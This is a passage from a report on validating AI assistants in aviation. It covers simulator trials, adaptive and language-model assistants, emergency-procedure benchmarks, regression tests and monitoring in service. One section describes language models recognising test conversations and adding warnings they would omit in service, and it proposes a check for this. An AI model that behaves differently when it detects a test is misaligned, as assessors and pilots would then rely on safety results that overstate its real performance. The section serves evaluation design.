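The simulation accounts for up to 720 of 795 person-days, about 90 per cent. The four one-day methods together needed at most 17 person-days and produced many of the most important findings, including the danger of false alerts, the missing measure of uncertainty, the neglected emergencies and the gaps in the company's plans. A developer with a small budget could reasonably do all four before booking a simulator.

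But the quicker methods mostly collect what people already know or suspect. The simulation showed that updates lagged, that controllers misread some signals and that ISA was too cautious for some of them, which would be difficult to learn from a still picture. Of the seven methods, only simulation could have measured how often controllers follow wrong advice. Most of the 90 days go on preparation and analysis, and running the sessions may take only a week, so planting an error in the advice would have added little time. A proper estimate of how often controllers miss such errors would take longer. If eight sessions fill a week, testing 30 controllers would take about four weeks.

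### Adapting ISA to each controller

One proposed change was to adapt ISA's advice to each controller's style. Some controllers leave larger gaps between aircraft than others, and a controller who is comfortable with small gaps may think ISA's proposals waste runway time. Users can already change the minimum time between aircraft, which is an example of what adaptation could do.

In the BAW412 example, suppose a controller lowers the minimum from 90 seconds to 75. With the Ryanair aircraft landing at 12:00:00 and BAW412 at 12:02:30, KLM321 fits exactly between them, at 12:01:15. It leaves 2 minutes and 45 seconds earlier than it would have under the 90-second minimum. If all aircraft were 75 seconds apart, the runway could handle 48 movements an hour instead of 40.

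The shorter gap leaves less room for error. If BAW412 arrives 20 seconds earlier than ISA predicted, it will land only 55 seconds after KLM321 takes off. With the longer minimum, ISA would have put BAW412 first, and the same error would have left 130 seconds between the two landings. Adaptation can also weaken ISA as a safety net. A cautious assistant is most useful to a controller who tends to leave too little time, but if it adapts to that controller's preferences, it will stop giving the warnings the controller most needs.

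Stroeve and colleagues warn that a controller who had made ISA less conservative could face greater liability after an accident, as could the company that allowed it, even if the company regularly checked the controller's competence. Teamwork could also suffer. For example, a controller starting a shift might inherit a sequence with gaps they would never have chosen. The company could limit the problem by enforcing a minimum and recording every change, but the controllers with the most to gain in efficiency would then gain less.

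Adjusting a setting by hand at least leaves ISA's software unchanged. The early focus groups had asked for an assistant that would keep learning from controllers' feedback. Such an assistant might come to suit each controller better, but after a few months it would no longer be the system the eight controllers had tried. Stroeve and colleagues' framework does not cover systems that change themselves in operation.

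## Assistants that are updated or built on language models

Most validation assumes that people use the same assistant that assessors tested. Stroeve and colleagues exclude from their framework two types of AI that can each break this assumption. One is adaptive systems, which keep changing in use, as ISA would if it learned from controllers' feedback. Two towers that began with identical software could then end up with different assistants.

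Generative systems compose new text, images or sound. Those that answer operators' questions mostly use a language model, which writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Even if nobody alters the model, a test covers very little of what it may write, because a pilot can ask it anything and may get a different answer to the same question. ISA, by comparison, can only rearrange a few aircraft.

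### Four kinds of change

A cockpit assistant that answers pilots' questions about faults could stop matching its assessment in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns in use | It picks up shortcuts from pilots' corrections | Tests of accuracy and security, and the share of errors that pilots caught | The analysis of who does which task |
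| The supplier replaces the model | A new version writes longer answers and makes different mistakes | The same tests, and any findings about explanations | The analysis of who does which task |
| Users change their habits | Pilots stop opening the handbook to check answers | Measurements of missed errors, workload and trust | Accuracy tests of the model alone |
| Operating conditions drift | The airline modifies a fuel system, but the assistant still searches the old handbook | Accuracy tests, and estimates of how often each fault occurs | Pilots' ability to catch the kinds of error they met in the test |

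In the last two rows the software stays the same, so comparing version numbers would not reveal the change. One change can also lead to another. For example, pilots may check the assistant's output less after the supplier installs a more accurate model. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposal for office teams that work with AI, asserts that experienced staff gradually get worse at catching AI errors without anyone noticing, but it gives no measurements.

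The US Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) ran into this problem in a recent flight trial of their iPad assistant, which searches manuals and checklists for guidance. FlightGlobal reports that 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 both with and without the assistant, an unusually strong design for aviation. According to Stanford University, the researchers were still analysing the results when they already had a new version that talks to pilots and has vision capabilities. The results may not apply to this version, because pilots who listen to advice may have more time to watch their instruments than pilots who read it, or may check the advice less.

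### Open questions and fluent errors

Assessors of a language-model assistant must first decide which inputs to test. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines the early deployment of a language-model system that translates texts to the American emergency number, 911, and is advertised as supporting 55 languages. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that serious errors affect no more than 1 per cent of messages would take about 300 messages without such an error in each language, or 16,500 across all 55. Those messages would also have to resemble what frightened people type. A dispatcher who cannot read the original message has little chance of noticing a mistake in the translation.

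Multiple-choice tests are cheaper. *Pre-Flight* (2026) has 300 questions on aviation operations, which practitioners wrote and reviewed. But these tests always list the right answer among the options, while a pilot may ask a question based on a false assumption that the assistant should correct.

Conversations add another difficulty, because a model's early mistakes become part of what it reads later. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a recorded flight over San Francisco Bay. In one run, a model fell into merely acknowledging the pilot's calls, and answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and told the pilot whom to contact next. It gave the correct instruction when the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, so a test of isolated questions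 would have missed the error.

The models also sounded more competent than they were, because they reliably imitated the way controllers speak but their transmissions were weaker in operational content. Several of the models were small and old, so current ones probably do better. The gap still matters for validation, because an operator who judges advice partly by how professional it sounds loses a useful warning sign. A seeded-error test for such an assistant should therefore use wrong answers that are as well written as the right ones.

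### Seventy-three emergencies, three runs each

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can carry out emergency procedures in a purpose-built software cockpit for two light aircraft. The model took the role of the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the switches while a colleague flies. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal in the aircraft's handbook and broke none of its safety rules. Each of 12 models attempted 73 emergencies three times.

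OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed best, succeeding in 159 of 219 runs, or 72.6 per cent. In 54 of its 60 failures, it achieved the essential outcome, such as restarting an engine, but did not meet some other requirement. It broke a safety rule in only six runs.

The model succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 emergencies. Its other 42 successes must have come from the remaining 34, with at most two on each, so it handled at least 21 emergencies correctly in one run but not in another. An assessor who tried each emergency once would have passed some of these and failed others by luck. If a model omits a vital step in 5 per cent of runs, an assessor has only a 14 per cent chance of seeing the omission in three runs, and needs 59 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

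Assistants with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max both succeeded in about 59 per cent of runs, but Gemini succeeded in all three runs of 31 emergencies and Qwen in all three runs of 37. Pilots might find the more consistent assistant easier to learn, since they could discover which emergencies it handles badly.

The models gave reasons for some of their mistakes that were plausible in general but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. A pilot with broad experience but little knowledge of that type of aircraft might well accept these reasons. However, the models had no access to the handbook, which a real assistant would have. The benchmark also involved no human pilots, so it cannot show how many of the errors a crew would have caught.

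### Pilots with a chat assistant

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in a flight simulator with 23 volunteer pilots. One was a chat assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, which could search aircraft manuals and other aviation material and answered questions by text or voice. The other was LISA, which the researchers had developed themselves, so they were evaluating their own system. LISA compares the state of the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings without waiting for a question.

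The pilots had to take off from a mountain airport on a very hot day in a fully loaded aircraft. In the first scenario, the engine was producing too little power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed if they abandoned the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but one runway led towards a canyon. The flaps also had to be up, contrary to what most pilots learn on common training aircraft. Pilots had two attempts.

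| Scenario | Passed with the chat assistant | Passed with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Dangerous runway and unfamiliar flap setting | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the chat assistant. It gave harmful advice even though it had access to manuals, although newer models may make fewer such errors. The rest of the gap may have little to do with language models. The chat assistant gave advice only when asked, and a pilot who did not notice the low reading had no reason to ask. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether the chat assistant made pilots perform worse overall.

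### When a model recognises a test

Like people, language models may behave differently when tested. Some models can tell many test conversations from real ones, and have written in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A simulator session contains many clues, such as invented callsigns, perfect spelling and three emergencies in an hour. If the model then adds warnings that it would leave out on an ordinary flight, the test will make it look safer than it is. A model could do this without intending to deceive, simply from having learned in training that questions worded like an exam call for complete answers.

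Assessors can check whether signs of a test change an assistant's answers by comparing its answers in tests with its answers in service. In a hypothetical example, the assistant omits a necessary warning in 20 of 2,000 test answers and 60 of 2,000 answers on real flights. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the real questions may have been harder. Assessors should therefore also ask the assistant the same questions twice, once with signs of a test and once without. If the answers differ, assessors should rely on those given without the signs.

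### Keeping the evidence up to date

The simplest precaution is to freeze the model, so that the version in service is the same as the version tested. This prevents the first two kinds of change but not the other two, and it delays improvements and security fixes. An organisation that uses a model on a supplier's servers needs a contract that forbids the supplier from replacing the model without notice.

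Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for disease in photographs of the retina could plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera, and to release the new version only if it still detects a stated share of diseased eyes. Such a plan is harder to write for an assistant that depends on another company's language model, because the assistant's developer may not know what the model's next version will do differently.

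Whether or not such a plan exists, developers need regression tests, which put the old and new versions through the same stored cases. The choice of score matters. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tested how well models extracted the action and details such as the callsign and taxiway from 1,000 transcribed ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi airport. On an average weighted by risk, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.69 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.68. When any error in the action or a critical detail counted as failure, Gemini passed on 25 per cent of transmissions and GPT-5.1 on 42 per cent. A developer who replaced GPT-5.1 with Gemini because of its higher average would have got a model that made critical errors in many more transmissions.

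A new version that passes can enter service in stages. It might first run alongside the old one with its output hidden from users, like the Kenyan clinics' assistant in shadow mode, then go to a few trained crews, and then to everyone. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post on EASA's draft guidance of June 2026, says the draft also allows for "shadow operations" to gather data. Shadow mode exposes errors and slow responses, but it can't show how people react to the advice.

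EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. Software can automatically count how often operators reject advice, but a fall in rejections may mean either that the assistant has improved or that people have stopped checking, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers. If an assistant is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time, an organisation could check 1,000 answers a month and investigate whenever 16 or more are wrong. It would get a false alarm about one month in 20. If the error rate doubled, it would have an 84 per cent chance of noticing in any given month.

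An assistant with a high success rate can still fail many times if it is used often. The vendor Hippocratic AI evaluated its own AI that telephones patients and reports a clinical safety score of 99.9 per cent over more than 10 million calls (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*). If that is the share of calls without a safety problem, about 10,000 calls had one. The score also does not measure whether a clinician would catch the system's mistakes, because the system talks to patients directly.

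Regular work without the assistant helps address changes in the people who use it. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, argue that pilots need deliberate practice to preserve their manual skills, and training in recognising when a system has drifted. They offer no measurements, but an organisation could collect its own by scheduling, say, one simulator session in five without the assistant. It would then learn whether skills were fading and whether people still did better with the assistant than without it.

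### When an update requires new tests with people

Testing 30 operators after every update would be too expensive, and never repeating the tests would leave the organisation relying on old results. One workable rule is:

An updated assistant should be tested with people again if the update changes what operators see or do. It should also be retested with people if it would exceed its safety limit assuming operators missed every error the update introduced.

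The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the second condition. In 10,000 stored cases, the old version made 100 errors. In tests, operators missed 20 per cent of them, so 20 got through, which is within the limit of 30. The new version makes only 60 errors, but 40 of them are new, and nobody knows whether operators would notice those. At the old miss rate, 12 of the 60 would get through. If operators missed all 40 new errors and 20 per cent of the other 20, 44 would get through. The organisation therefore has to repeat the tests, even though the new version is more accurate. If only 15 of the 60 errors were new, at most 24 would get through, and the organisation could skip the tests.

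An error counts as old only if the previous version gave the same wrong answer to the same question. With a language model, developers should ask each question several times, because a single run may miss an error that the old version sometimes made.

The rule is strict, since operators would probably catch some of the new errors. A developer can reduce the burden by showing that the new errors closely resemble errors from earlier tests. The rule is also incomplete, because it assumes that people keep catching old errors as reliably as before. To check that, the organisation needs to plant errors at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has updated the software, for example in the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose.

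### Extending existing methods or waiting for new ones

Some researchers are already adapting established methods. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) test AI agents on a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers, and expert instructors help evaluate them. This approach draws on long experience of what a competent controller does. Much of the rest of validation also applies to assistants built on language models. Seeded-error tests work whatever kind of software produced the answers, and the Kenyan trial showed that researchers can randomise clinicians' access to a language-model assistant as they would access to any other tool.

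European regulators are slowly moving in the same direction. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency would later extend the framework to generative AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the June draft covers language models but would allow off-the-shelf ones only within strict limits on how critical their function is.

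The opposing view is that language models should stay out of safety-critical decisions until new validation methods exist. Published tests give this view some support. Chang and colleagues judged even GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, far from reliable enough for operational use. *Pre-Flight* treats tests like its own as a precondition for using generative AI even in operations that are not safety-critical. The main argument for caution is that examinations designed for people rely on traits that people share. An examiner who sees a trainee handle 20 conflicts well can reasonably expect the trainee to handle a similar one. This inference is weaker for a model that can complete an emergency procedure in one run and omit a step in the next. Adding test cases reduces the problem, but nobody can list every question operators might ask.

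How much of this uncertainty is tolerable depends on how freely the assistant can write and how long the operator has to check. An assistant that uses a language model only to find the right checklist, and displays the approved text unchanged, can make only a limited number of mistakes. If the handbook has 120 checklists, assessors can test the choice among them with many wordings of each fault, and a pilot can compare the checklist's title with the warning light. Existing methods can handle such an assistant, and probably also one that drafts an explanation for someone who has half an hour to check it. At an EASA event, Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a language-model assistant for troubleshooting, a task that may often allow such checks.

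When an assistant composes its own instructions during an engine fire, the pilot has seconds to judge a procedure that may never have existed before. Until developers can show that pilots reliably catch invented steps under those conditions, the case for keeping such assistants out of the decision is stronger than the case for allowing them. However, a ban would also exclude assistants that would have saved lives, and pilots might consult a general chatbot on their own tablets instead. Developers could meanwhile collect the missing evidence in simulators, where a wrong answer harms nobody.
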